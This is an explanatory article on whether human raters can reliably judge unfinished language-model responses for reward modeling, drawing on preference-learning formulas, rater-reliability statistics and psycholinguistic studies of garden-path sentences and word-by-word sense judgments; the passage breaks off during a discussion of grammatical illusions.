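# Can human raters reliably judge unfinished model outputs?

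## What a label on unfinished text could mean

Language models write a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To teach a model which responses people like, developers usually have people pick the better of two finished responses to the same prompt, then train a second model to predict their choices. Some methods need a score earlier, for example after fifty tokens. The text up to that point is a *prefix*, and a finished response that continues it is a *completion*. One prefix has many possible completions, which makes a human judgment of a prefix hard to interpret. A rater who calls a half-written answer good may mean that it reads well so far, that it will probably turn out well, or that it could still turn out well, and an answer can be good in one of these senses but not another.

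### How choices become a score

It is hard to judge a response's quality in absolute terms. The quality of a summary, for example, depends on its coherence, faithfulness and conciseness, so researchers more often show people two or more responses and ask which one they prefer, as *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) explains. The recorded choice is a *preference label*. A *reward model* learns from many such labels to give any response a single number, its reward.

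The bridge from choices to numbers is a formula that *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) traces to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for two responses and $r$ for the reward. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the probability that a person prefers $y_1$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

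Only the difference between the rewards matters. Equal rewards mean a coin flip, a lead of 1 means that people choose the leader 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training runs the formula in reverse: the choices are known, and the training algorithm adjusts $r$ until those choices become as probable as possible. With $y^w$ for the response that the person chose and $y^l$ for the other, this amounts to minimizing

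$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^w) - r(x,y^l)\big)\Big]$$

A confident mistake produces a large loss. The loss is about 2.13 when the rejected response scores 2 points higher than the chosen one, compared with about 0.13 when the chosen response is ahead by the same margin.

The formula works the same way when $y_1$ and $y_2$ are prefixes instead of finished texts. But *The History and Risks* lists several presumptions behind ordinary preference training, including that pairwise preferences are a suitable basis for human values. Using prefixes also presumes that a judgment of part of a text can substitute for a judgment of the whole.

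A *prefix label* comes from a person who has seen only the prefix. An *inherited label* comes from a person who judged the finished responses. The researcher then cuts the responses short and keeps the label, so nobody has judged the shortened text itself. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) used inherited labels to train reward models on the first half or less of each response.

### Why anyone would score half a response

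One reason to score unfinished text is reward-guided search. *From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which the language model writes several candidate continuations, each a token, a chunk or a sentence long. A reward model scores each candidate together with the text before it, and only the top few go on to the next round. Until the response ends, the reward model is scoring prefixes.

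Another reason to judge unfinished answers is to save compute. A system that samples sixteen answers and keeps the best one discards the other fifteen, so it can save compute by abandoning the bad ones early. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) cites work that pruned 50–75% of samples early in generation with little loss of quality.

Scores on unfinished text can also help assign credit. A single score for a thousand-word answer doesn't show a training algorithm which passage earned it. For reasoning problems, researchers therefore train *process reward models*, which give a score after every step of a solution. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* that the model computes each score from the problem and all the steps so far, without access to later ones. A process reward model is therefore also a *prefix-level reward model*, meaning any reward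 model that is meant to score text still being written.

### Three questions behind one rating

Suppose a rater sees a prefix and a scale from 1 to 10. The rater could be answering any of these:

- How good is the text so far? (its *current quality*)
- How good will the finished text probably be? (its *expected quality*)
- How good could the finished text become? (its *potential*)

Suppose prefix A would score 7 as it stands, and its completions are equally likely to score 9 or 1. It might be a bold answer whose central claim is either right or badly wrong. Prefix B would score 5 as it stands, and its completions always score 6.

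| | Prefix A | Prefix B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current quality | 7 | 5 | A |
| Expected quality | ½ × 9 + ½ × 1 = 5 | 6 | B |
| Potential | 9 | 6 | A |

Two careful raters can disagree about this pair without either of them making a mistake.

Which of the three a reward model should predict depends on how the system will use the prefix. If the system will continue the chosen prefix once and return the result, the model should predict expected quality, and B is the right choice. If the system will continue it twice and can reliably tell which result is better, A is the right choice. The probability that at least one of A's two completions scores 9 is ¾, so the better of them averages ¾ × 9 + ¼ × 1 = 7. With more tries, the right target gets closer to potential. Current quality matters for its own sake mainly when somebody will read the text as it stands.

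Expected quality also depends on the *continuation policy*, that is, on whatever writes the rest. Let $p$ be the chance that A ends well. Its expected quality is $9p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 8p$, which exceeds B's 6 as soon as $p$ is above 0.625. A somewhat better writer at the keyboard reverses the ranking, with not one word of either prefix changed. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, build this dependence into their definition. They study agents that fix software bugs in a series of steps, and for a history $h_t$ of $t$ steps they define the prefix value as

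$$V(h_t) = \Pr[\,Y = 1 \mid h_t, \pi, \text{budget } B - t\,]$$

where $Y = 1$ means that the agent succeeds, $\pi$ is the agent that carries on and $B - t$ is the number of steps it has left. To measure $V$, they restart the agent from many points of a failed run and count successes, which took 331 continuations per run on average. A human rater has nothing of the kind to go on and presumably imagines some continuation, quite possibly the one the rater would write. Even the counting is noisy. Li and colleagues train on data with 16 sampled continuations per prefix, and a prefix with a true success chance of 50% will then show a rate that is typically off by about 12 percentage points.

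Comparing completions measures another quantity, which is how often one text's completion beats the other's. If A and B are each finished once, A wins half the time, 9 to 6, and loses half the time, 1 to 6. A reward model fitted to a large number of labels inherited from these comparisons would give the two prefixes equal rewards, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses how often a text wins but not by how much. So A can be better than B, worse or level, depending on which quantity the label measures, even though the facts about how A ends stay the same.

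Instructions can easily leave unclear whether "better" means better so far or better in the end. When Xie and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare partial answers, they warned it that the answers might be incomplete and told it to choose the better one anyway, without specifying which sense they meant. People don't seem to separate the two questions on their own. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) reports that people comparing short clips of behavior consider where a clip starts and ends as well as the reward collected during it.

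### Agreement is not accuracy

*Reliability* is how consistently different raters, or the same rater on two occasions, judge the same text. It is imperfect even for finished responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and preferred the same response 68% of the time.

Raw percentage agreement overstates how reliable raters are, because some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this for two raters. It equals $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha makes the same correction for any number of raters, handles missing ratings, and on a graded scale can count 2 against 9 as a worse disagreement than 5 against 6. The correction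 can be large. If two raters each approve 70% of responses, chance alone would produce 58% agreement, so an observed agreement of 80% gives a kappa of only 0.52.

Even perfect agreement between raters, a kappa of 1, would not make a prefix label right. If raters judged a hundred pairs like A and B, in shuffled order, by how the text reads, they would pick A every time and kappa would be 1. Yet the texts they picked would finish at 5 on average, and the ones they rejected at 6. Adding raters would not help, because averaging cancels only the errors that differ from one person to the next. Raters could avoid some of the error by judging how well each text will probably finish instead of how it reads. But even raters who knew the odds and picked B would be wrong in the half of the pairs where A finishes at 9, and no reader of the prefix could avoid that error.

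*Stability* is how little a rater's judgment of a prefix changes after they read the rest of the text. Low stability often has causes other than carelessness. A rater who forecasts A's ending perfectly gives it a 5, and then has to move up or down by four points every time. A good forecaster's changes should average out to zero, as these do, whereas the rating of 7 for current quality falls by two points on average. If completion ratings are on average lower or higher than prefix ratings, then raters are too hopeful or too harsh about endings, or they were never forecasting. High stability alone is weak evidence of good judgment, since a rater who stops paying attention after the first paragraph has it too.

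*Validity* is whether the label measures what the reward model needs. Labels on finished text can already fail this test. The outputs written to be excellent in *JudgmentBench* (2026) were nearly always the longer ones. Annotators later returned to pairs they had judged before, now with the lengths inverted, and their win rate for the excellent outputs fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. In clinical answers, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that pairwise preference went together with *worse* scores on safety-critical criteria, and here too the winners were longer. (Prefixes cut at the same length would at least remove that cue.)

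In work in progress by Shen and colleagues, a person with a software-engineering background marked the first mistake in failed runs of the coding agent. The researchers then restarted the agent from just before and just after the marked steps to compare its chances of success. At 5 of the 10 steps they tested, the chance of success had not dropped. Claude Opus 5.5, labeling the same runs from the same pages, gave the same answer as the person on 15 of 30 failed runs, which was more than either shared with any of the study's automated judges. Of the 12 tested steps that Claude marked, 9 showed no drop. With one human annotator and ten steps, the percentages mean little. The annotator also read whole runs, which should be easier than judging a prefix. Still, the two labelers agreed fairly well with each other about something other than the agent's chance of success.

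### How little direct evidence there is

A study would settle much of this if it had several people rate a prefix of the same model responses, read on, and then rate the completions, with instructions specifying which of the three questions they are answering. Ten differently worded searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study that had people rate prefixes of model responses and then the completions. The searches did not cover PubMed or the open web, so one may well exist.

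The "human preferences" in Xie and colleagues' study came from GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. The study reports that reward models agree with these preferences on prefixes more than 65% of the time. Researchers often use models in place of human raters because human preference data are costly, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. Other studies use no human preferences, real or simulated. *InCo-DPO* (2025) found a correlation of 0.81 between the reward for the first 100 tokens and the reward for the full response, and *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) found one that rose from 0.51 after the first block of text to 0.97 after the third. In both, a reward model gave both scores, so the correlations measure only how consistent the model's scores are.

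Among studies with human raters, *LitArc-Bench* (Su, Wei and colleagues, 2026) comes closest in design. It had 81 adults read literary excerpts in seven segments and rate each segment as soon as they had read it. They were told not to read ahead or revise earlier answers. The resulting 430 questionnaires contain judgments of prefixes, but they cover the emotion a passage evokes, not the quality of the writing. Agreement was modest. A typical reader's ratings correlated with the average of the other readers' ratings at 0.52 for how pleasant the passage felt and 0.27 for how stirring it felt.

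In *FrankenReport* (Jiang, Ramos and colleagues, 2026), 100 participants rated early, middle and full drafts of sections in AI-written reports, with an alpha of 0.43. The material suits this question, but the drafts are incomplete in the wrong way, because even the early ones are whole texts that took less work to produce. Participants also saw all three versions together.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) provides the most suggestive figures, though only by accident. To check an automated grader, it had four annotators label 48 responses as correct, incorrect or erroneous, and a length limit had cut off ten of them. Average kappa was 0.63 on the 38 complete responses and 0.14 on the ten fragments. Ten is a tiny sample, and cut-off answers are also long, which may make them harder to label anyway. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), where 258 of 900 answers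 were cut off, gives some support to the explanation based on length. Its three best automated judges disagreed with the main human annotator on 20–23% of the truncated answers, but also on 18–19% of the longer complete ones. Neither study had people label the same answers again in finished form, so neither shows whether the labels would have stayed the same.

The evidence on people therefore has to come from studies that each include part of the missing design. Readers judge sentences before the last word arrives, mock jurors give a verdict halfway through the evidence, and annotators mark the first bad step in a solution. These tasks differ from rating half a chatbot answer. In each case, it matters which of the three questions people were answering and whether they ever saw the ending.

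## How readers commit to an interpretation early and revise it incompletely

People interpret a sentence as they read it, fitting each word into the structure and meaning they have built so far. This usually works so well that nobody notices it, so psychologists study it with *garden-path sentences*, which suggest one interpretation at first and later rule it out. A reader halfway through such a sentence is in roughly the same position as a rater with half a response, because both have formed a view that the rest of the text may not fit.

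### One sentence, word by word

The standard example is "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib." The word "while" opens a subordinate clause, so the reader expects a main clause later. "Dressed" is ambiguous, because Anna could be dressing somebody else or getting dressed herself. When they reach "the baby," most readers believe that Anna is dressing the baby, and they expect the main clause to follow with its own subject, such as "she sang."

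Then the reader reaches "played." It needs a subject, and the only candidate is the baby, which the reader has already taken as the object of "dressed." Ceháková and Chromý (2023), in *Garden-path sentences and the diversity of their (mis)representations*, describe the repair, called *reanalysis*, following an earlier proposal by Fodor and Inoue. The reader attaches "played" to the sentence anyway, then fixes the resulting problems one at a time. The baby becomes the subject of "played," which leaves "dressed" without an object, so the reader reinterprets it as "dressed herself." To finish the reanalysis, the reader must also drop the belief that Anna dressed the baby. A reader who skips that step ends up believing that the baby played in the crib while Anna dressed it.

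A comma after "dressed" would prevent all of this. It also gives experimenters an ideal control sentence, with the same words in the same order and no ambiguity.

### How surprising is "played"?

One influential theory explains the difficulty at "played" by how unexpected the word is. The *surprisal* of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it:

$$s(w_t) = -\log_2 P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

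Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. If "she" follows "While Anna dressed the baby" a quarter of the time, its surprisal there is 2 bits. According to surprisal theory, a word's reading time rises in proportion to its surprisal.

Invented probabilities can show what the theory implies for "played." Suppose that at "baby" a reader gives a 98% chance to the interpretation in which Anna dresses the baby and 2% to the one in which the baby begins the main clause. "Played" is impossible under the first interpretation and has a 5% chance under the second, so its probability is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, a surprisal of 10 bits. With the comma in place, only the second interpretation is possible, so the probability is 0.05 and the surprisal is 4.3 bits. Leaving out the comma therefore adds 5.6 bits, which equals $-\log_2 0.02$, the surprisal of learning that the 2% interpretation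 was right.

In its usual form the theory has no separate repair stage. The reader keeps several readings in play, each with a probability, and shifts probability between them as words arrive. The rival view is that readers keep one reading, or very few, and have to rebuild when it fails. The difference matters for rating prefixes. Expected quality is an average over possible endings, and a mind that naturally holds weighted alternatives is better placed to estimate it than one that holds a single guess. (The structure of a sentence is of course a far narrower matter than how an answer will turn out.)

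### What 2,000 readers did

*Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation* (Huang, Arehalli and colleagues, 2024) tested the theory on 2,000 people. Dashes hid the words of each sentence. Each key press revealed the next word and turned the previous one back into dashes, so participants could not reread. Each person read 92 sentences, with only four from any experimental condition, to keep them from getting used to the ambiguity. The researchers measured how much longer people spent on a word than on the same word in an unambiguous control sentence.

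Three of the seven constructions were classic garden paths. The slowdowns below are for the word after "remained," where they were largest.

| Garden-path sentence | Control | First reading | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm | The girl who was fed the lamb … | She gave food to the lamb | 202 ms |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm | When the girl attacked, the lamb … | She attacked the lamb | 150 ms |
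| The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm | The girl found that the lamb … | She came across the lamb | 64 ms |

The other constructions were agreement errors, relative clauses that attach to the nearer or the farther of two nouns, and relative clauses such as "the bus driver that the kids followed." They slowed readers less, and in two cases the slowdown was indistinguishable from zero.

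Huang and colleagues calculated the slowdown that surprisal predicts using probabilities from two language models, one of them the small version of GPT-2. They used ordinary sentences from the same experiment to estimate how much reading time each bit of surprisal adds. With GPT-2, each bit added about 1.1 ms to the reading time of the word itself and another 1.1 ms to that of the next word. At that rate, the 5.6 bits in the Anna example would slow the next word by about 6 ms, but the observed slowdown for sentences of that type is 150 ms. Producing that slowdown from the surprisal of one word would take 134 extra bits, which would make the word about 10⁴⁰ times less probable.

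The models' actual predictions fell short by about as much. For the "fed" sentences, GPT-2 predicted a slowdown of 7 ms, but readers slowed by 202 ms. Across all the constructions with a clear effect, the observed slowdown was 5 to 31 times the predicted one, or 3 to 27 times in a more conservative analysis. The models also failed to rank the three garden paths, predicting similar slowdowns for all of them.

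A newer, stronger model than GPT-2 would probably not help. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried 409 sets of surprisal estimates and found that larger models with more training data predicted *smaller* garden-path effects. They also tracked the eyes of 368 people who saw whole sentences and could look back. When readers went straight on from the critical word, GPT-2's prediction was close: they had spent 17 ms longer on the word than in the control sentence, and it predicted 12 ms. The predictions for looking back were far too low. Readers looked back from that word 92% more often than in the control sentence, but the largest prediction was 8%. When they did look back, they took 313 ms longer to get past the word, compared with a predicted 29 ms.

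Surprisal alone cannot explain the extra time readers spend on garden-path sentences, even if reading time rises faster than in proportion to surprisal, because words of equal surprisal take different amounts of time. Timkey and colleagues compared garden-path words with ordinary words of equal surprisal. At 12 to 15 bits, readers who looked back took about 1.8 seconds to get past the difficulty in garden-path sentences and 0.8 seconds in ordinary ones.

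### Wrong probabilities or a missing repair stage?

These failures may mean either that the difficulty doesn't come from predictability, or that it does but language models have different expectations from people. *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen, 2022) was an early attempt to defend surprisal using the second explanation. It counted unexpected grammar separately from unexpected words, in case people care more about grammar than language models do. The predicted slowdowns grew but were still about ten times too small.

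Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, accounted for much more of the slowdown by training GPT-2 on reading times. They adjusted the model until its surprisal matched the slowdowns in some of Huang and colleagues' sentences, then tested it on others that shared neither the ambiguous verbs nor the critical words. This training raised the share of the slowdown that the small GPT-2 accounted for from 7% to 73% in "fed" sentences, from 15% to 73% in "attacked" sentences and from 19% to 83% in "found" sentences. Training on "fed" sentences alone also raised the predicted slowdowns for the other two types, and the retrained models predicted reading times on ordinary text better than before.

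Yoshida and colleagues also tried the method on relative clauses, whose difficulty researchers usually attribute to memory, and their best model reached only 22% of the human effect. Since the method can't fit every effect, its success on other sentences challenges the view that the failure of off-the-shelf models disproves surprisal theory. But it doesn't show that readers have the expectations the retrained model has. That model is worse at predicting actual text, and it got its probabilities from the same slowdowns that the theory is supposed to explain. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge this problem and ask what evidence could count against surprisal theory if any training procedure is allowed. They also fitted only the times between key presses, and predicting when readers look back would be a harder test.

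The opposing proposal comes from Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*. They argue that what costs time is the change in a reader's beliefs about the *structure* of the sentence, whatever the word that causes it. In the simplest version of their measure, surprisal splits into two parts:

$$s(w_t) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{beliefs after } w_t \,\|\, \text{beliefs before}\big)}_{\text{change in structural belief}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 P(w_t \mid \text{structure},\, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\big]}_{\text{surprise at the word itself}}$$

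The first term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The expectation in the second term is over the beliefs after the word. In the Anna example, the 10 bits for "played" divide into 5.6 for the change of structure and 4.3 for the choice of this verb over others. A more unusual verb, such as "doomscrolled," would increase the second part and could leave the first unchanged.

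This version of the measure can never exceed surprisal, so any improvement must come from leaving out the second part. Of the measures that Zhou and colleagues compared, only theirs ranked the three types of garden path in the same order of difficulty as human readers did, with "found" easiest and "fed" hardest. It was no better than the others at predicting which sentences within a type would be hard, and it still underestimated the slowdowns. The best-fitting versions gave more weight to the most likely structures and less to the many unlikely ones, as one would expect if readers drop unlikely interpretations altogether.

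Neither paper settles how many interpretations people hold at once. Yoshida and colleagues point out that surprisal and reanalysis could both be right, with surprisal describing what the reader computes and reanalysis describing how. But the rereading data are hard to explain unless readers make some kind of repair, which would mean they had already committed to an interpretation.

### A slowdown is not a verdict

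Huang and colleagues' data are evidence against treating these slowdowns as a moment-by-moment rating, with a slower word meaning a worse opinion of the text. Sentences with a plain grammatical error ("the doctors stops working") slowed readers by 57 ms, while the "attacked" and "fed" sentences, which are grammatical, slowed them by 150 and 202 ms. If slowdowns measured opinion, readers would think worse of these grammatical sentences than of the ones with an error.

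The study also had a hundred people rate the plausibility of sentence beginnings, such as "The little girl fed the lamb", on a scale from 1 to 7, though for a different purpose. These ratings had no significant relation to the size of the later slowdown in any of the three constructions. The test was weak, because all the fragments scored between 4 and 7 and participants saw them as complete sentences. But it gives no reason to use plausibility ratings in place of the slowdown, or the reverse.

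Slowing down while reading a sentence doesn't show that the reader eventually understood it. *Good enough processing*, a review by Frances (2024), describes an experiment in which readers who later answered a question about the sentence correctly had not slowed down more than those who answered incorrectly.

### Misreadings that outlast the sentence

More important for prefix labels, people often still believe their first, mistaken reading after they finish the sentence. In 2001 Christianson and colleagues gave people sentences like the one about Anna and asked yes-or-no questions about the mistaken reading, such as "Did Anna dress the baby?" The right answer is no. According to Ceháková and Chromý's account of this and later studies, people answered correctly only about half the time. Many had evidently understood that the baby was playing and still believed that Anna had dressed it.

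Accuracy depends heavily on the type of sentence. *Cloze, Frequency, Surprisal, or Plausibility?* (Ceháková and Chromý, 2026) reports that accuracy in earlier experiments ranged from around 80% to around 20%. The higher figure was for "The publisher called up the editor and the author refused …," where readers first think that the publisher called both people. The lower figure was for "The player tossed the ball interfered with the other team," where somebody tossed the ball *to* the player.

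In 2002, Ferreira and colleagues based a general theory on such errors. They argued that comprehension is usually only *good enough*, meaning that people analyze a sentence as deeply as the task requires and otherwise rely on plausibility and rules of thumb. They also noted that people misread simple passives, often reporting that the dog did the biting after reading "The dog was bitten by the man." Frances found 531 works that cite the 2002 paper but only 21 that tested its claims directly on healthy adults, and their evidence was mixed.

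Other experiments looked for signs of the sentence structure readers had built. Slattery and colleagues used sentences such as "After the bank manager telephoned David's mother grew worried and gave himself …," in which "himself" clashes with "mother." Readers slowed down at "himself," so they must have understood that the mother was doing the giving. Huang and Ferreira later added questions and found the same slowdown on trials where readers answered incorrectly. Readers seem able to get the new structure at least partly right without giving up the old belief. The old belief can also disrupt their reading of the next sentence. Slattery and colleagues used another passage that began "While Frank dried off the truck …," where the truck turned out to be the subject of the main clause, about a stray dog peeing on it. Readers then stumbled over the next sentence, in which Frank finished drying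 himself off.

Li and Futrell (2024), in *An information-theoretic model of shallow and deep language comprehension*, offer a model of why readers might stop too soon. A reader starts from an expectation $p_0(w)$ about what the text will say, and evidence from the actual text $x$ gradually overrides it:

$$p_t(w \mid x) \propto p_0(w)\, e^{-\lambda_0 t\, d(w,x)}$$

Here $d(w,x)$ is the distance between an interpretation and the text, $t$ is processing time and $\lambda_0$ sets the speed. If a text says that a storyteller turns an incident into "an amusing antidote," the expected word, "anecdote," differs from the printed one by two letters. If "anecdote" starts out 1,000 times as likely, the two words become equally likely when $e^{2\lambda_0 t} = 1000$, or $\lambda_0 t \approx 3.5$. If it starts out only 10 times as likely, this takes a third of the time. Readers in the model move on once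 further effort brings little change, which can happen while "anecdote" is still more likely, so they continue with the wrong word.

Expectation seems to matter in the experiments too. Ceháková and Chromý (2026) compared several possible causes of difficulty across 11 types of Czech sentence. The best predictor was *cloze probability*, which researchers measure by stopping a sentence partway and asking people to continue it. It predicted both how much readers slowed down and how often they kept the misreading.

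### Or are hard sentences just hard?

Another possible explanation is that confusing sentences cause mistakes of every kind, and researchers notice only the kind they ask about. Frances reports a Czech study by Chromý that asked about the initial misreading and also about errors that no reading of the sentence could have produced. Garden-path sentences led to more wrong answers on both kinds of question, and Chromý concluded that such sentences are simply difficult to analyze. Frances replies that people may treat a complex sentence as generally ambiguous and accept several interpretations, including ones the grammar never allowed. The ambiguity would still be unresolved, but this explanation drops the claim that the *first* reading is what persists.

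The data from Huang and colleagues bear on this, because they asked both sorts of question about the three English constructions. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Sentence type | Misreading: garden path | Misreading: control | Other question: garden path | Other question: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fed the lamb" | 44.1 | 77.8 | 92.2 | 96.4 |
| "attacked the lamb" | 37.0 | 62.7 | 91.2 | 92.2 |
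| "found the lamb" | 78.7 | 87.3 | 94.5 | 92.9 |

For the "fed" sentences, the ambiguity lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on questions such as "Did the girl feed the lamb?" and by 4 points on other questions. For the "attacked" sentences, the drops were 26 points and 1 point. If readers had been generally confused, accuracy should have fallen more evenly across the two kinds of question. The other questions may have been easier, which would hide some of the confusion, but that seems unlikely to account for the whole gap. Two of the scores are also below the 50% that guessing would give, so these readers either believed the wrong thing or tended to say yes.

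In the control version, which includes the comma, 37% of people still gave the wrong answer about the "attacked" sentences. If a girl attacks and a lamb stays calm, it is reasonable to suppose that she attacked the lamb. So well over half of the 63% who answered wrongly in the garden-path version might have done so anyway. But inference doesn't explain all the errors. Frances describes a Japanese experiment with sentences that ruled out any such inference, and people still misread them.

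Both explanations probably hold for some sentences. Ceháková and Chromý's four Czech experiments from 2023 included open-ended questions about what people had understood. Most people arrived at a coherent and correct interpretation. Some kept incompatible pieces of an interpretation, and others never formed a coherent one.

### From sentences to half-written responses

Model responses seldom contain sentences like these, but an unfinished response can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a response begins "The obvious fix is to restart the server" and continues "but that would delete your data." A rater who sees only the first part may take it for advice and score it as bad advice. Reminding raters that the text is unfinished might not help much. Huang and colleagues' participants could see from the dashes that more words were coming, and they still misinterpreted the sentences at first.

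If raters commit in this way, their forecasts will tend to be too extreme. Suppose a prefix has an 80% chance of leading to an output of quality 9 and a 20% chance of leading to one of quality 1. The expected quality is 7.4, but a rater who imagines only the likelier ending will say 9. This is a hypothesis, since nobody in these experiments forecast quality. The cloze results suggest testing it on prefixes with one obvious continuation that the model did not write.

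Incomplete revision can bias the labels on *finished* text. A rater who has scored the prefix may still mark the response down for the restart advice after reading on and learning that the response warned against it. The two ratings would then agree, which would look like stability. A study that asks people to rate a prefix and then the completion therefore needs a second group who see only the completion.

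The size of the effect in these experiments does not transfer to model responses. Researchers chose these verbs because they mislead, and left out commas that a careful writer would include. Later text can also correct a misreading if the two conflict strongly enough. Ceháková and Chromý cite an experiment in which fewer people believed that a man had hunted a deer when the deer "paced in the zoo" than when it "ran into the woods." A paragraph on why restarting is dangerous should contradict a misreading even more clearly. But Ceháková and Chromý also cite evidence that the longer readers hold a misreading, the harder it is to abandon, and readers of a response may hold one for a hundred words instead of two.

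How far raters commit to an interpretation probably depends on their task. In one experiment that Frances reviews, people read that an old man was heading for the bank, then learned that he had to swim there. The river sense of "bank" later came to mind more readily, but only if the task after each sentence had required them to think about its meaning. Other readers read a truly ambiguous sentence ("the maid of the princess who scratched herself") faster than clear versions of it, apparently because they never decided who had scratched herself. A rater who only has to enter a number may likewise not decide whether a passage is advice or a warning.

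Reading times show where people had trouble, and comprehension questions show what they came to believe, but neither measures preference. A misreading affects a rating only if it concerns something the rater cares about. Someone who wrongly thinks that Anna dressed the baby may like the sentence as much as someone who read it correctly.

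## Word-by-word judgments of whether a sentence still makes sense

In the *stops-making-sense task*, a type of reading experiment, people judge sentences before they are finished. Each sentence appears one word at a time, and the reader presses one key to see the next word or a "no" key as soon as the sentence stops making sense. This is close to collecting a prefix label after every word, because a reader who asks for the next word is in effect approving the text so far.

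Raters answer only yes or no, and they judge whether the words make sense rather than how good they are. But researchers can check these answers, which is hard to do with a rating of half an answer. The beginning of a sentence still makes sense if at least one sensible sentence starts that way, so "no" is strictly correct only when every possible ending would be nonsense. Of the three questions a rater might be answering, this judgment is closest to the one about potential.

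### Horses cannot surrender

"The cowboy signalled the horse to surrender his weapons quietly" makes sense until "surrender," which horses cannot do. In *Evidence for the Immediate Use of Verb Control Information in Sentence Processing*, Boland, Tanenhaus and Garnsey (1990) wrote 28 such sentences and paired each with a sensible version. In this example, the sensible version replaces the horse with an outlaw. They also turned both versions into questions, such as "Which horse did the cowboy signal to surrender his weapons quietly?"

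The questions tested how soon readers use what they know about a verb. For example, readers know that if a cowboy signals somebody to surrender, the one he signals is the one who surrenders. According to an earlier theory, readers ignore this knowledge at first and assume that the candidate they read most recently is the one who surrenders. In the question, that candidate is the cowboy, who can surrender, so the theory predicts that readers will notice the problem later than they do in the statement.

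The 32 undergraduates noticed the oddness as early in questions as in statements, with rejections rising sharply at "surrender" in both. By the end, they had rejected 77% of the odd sentences in each form, compared with 8% of the sensible questions and 7% of the sensible statements.

A second experiment changed the verb. In "Which horse did the cowboy refuse to surrender to the authorities?" the cowboy is the one who would surrender the horse, so the question makes sense. Students rejected 14% of such questions, compared with 70% of those with "signal." Both versions contain "horse" and "surrender," so the students were not just reacting to an unlikely pair of words.

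Many readers needed a few more words before they objected. Counting sensible and odd sentences together, readers in the first experiment had not yet rejected the sentence in 96% of trials at "to" and 82% at "surrender," then 71%, 62% and 56% at the last three words. Only about a third of the rejections came at the verb, so a researcher who stopped the sentence there and collected a label would have missed most of the objections those readers went on to make. Readers never objected to 23% of the odd sentences, and faster readers were somewhat more likely to accept them.

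Readers also rejected sensible sentences, between 14% and 20% of them in the second experiment. Mistakes of this sort matter a great deal when real failures are rare. Suppose that 100 prefixes in 1,000 have gone wrong, and that raters reject 70% of those and 17% of the sound ones. They will make 70 correct rejections and 153 mistaken ones, so fewer than a third of their "no" labels will be right. (Raters who knew that failures were rare might say "no" less readily.)

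### When "no" comes too early

In 1989 Tanenhaus and colleagues used the same task with questions like these, according to *Exercise 12.4*, from an online introduction to psycholinguistics:

- Which article did the secretary call on the office phone?
- Which movie did your brother remind to watch the show?

Neither question makes sense, because nobody can phone an article or remind a movie. Both would make sense with a person in place of the article or the movie. Readers began to press "no" at "call" in the first question, but not until "to," one word after the verb, in the second.

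They were right to wait at "remind." A "no" there would have been premature, because the question could have continued "you to watch?", with the movie as the thing to watch. The word "to" rules out that continuation. "Remind" needs someone to remind, and because nobody is named before "to," the movie is the only candidate. No ending can now make the question make sense, so "no" is justified.

The exercise treats "call" as the point where the first question stops making sense. By the strict standard that is too early, because the question could still become "Which article did the secretary call about?" or "Which article did the secretary call misleading?" Readers who pressed "no" at "call" turned out to be right about the sentence they were reading, but they had rejected a beginning with good endings, presumably because they did not think of them.

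In *Verb Argument Structure in Parsing and Interpretation* (1995), Boland and others compared three classes of verb and found a similar pattern. With verbs that usually take only an object, such as "visit," readers judged that the sentence stopped making sense at the verb if the object was implausible. With verbs that allow another role, they kept accepting the sentence as long as the noun could plausibly fill one of the roles. A librarian can't read a child, for example, but "Which child did the librarian read" can continue "the story to?" Readers apparently look ahead only to the roles that a verb normally provides, not to every ending the language allows.

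A rater judging half an answer has the same difficulty on a larger scale, because the judgment depends on what the rater thinks could follow. Suppose a proof begins by assuming the opposite of the statement to be proved. A rater who knows about proof by contradiction can think of a sensible continuation and will wait, while one who doesn't may mark the first line as a mistake.

### Approving a sentence that means nothing

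Readers make the opposite mistake with *grammatical illusions*, which are ungrammatical sentences that people tend to accept. The best-known example is "More people have been to Russia than I have." *The Anatomy of a Comparative Illusion* (Wellwood, Pancheva and colleagues, 2018) explains the error by comparing it with "More people have been to Russia than elephants have." The elephant sentence is strange but clear. It means that the number of people who have been there is greater than the number of elephants who have. The original sentence has no second number to compare because it has "I" in place of "elephants."

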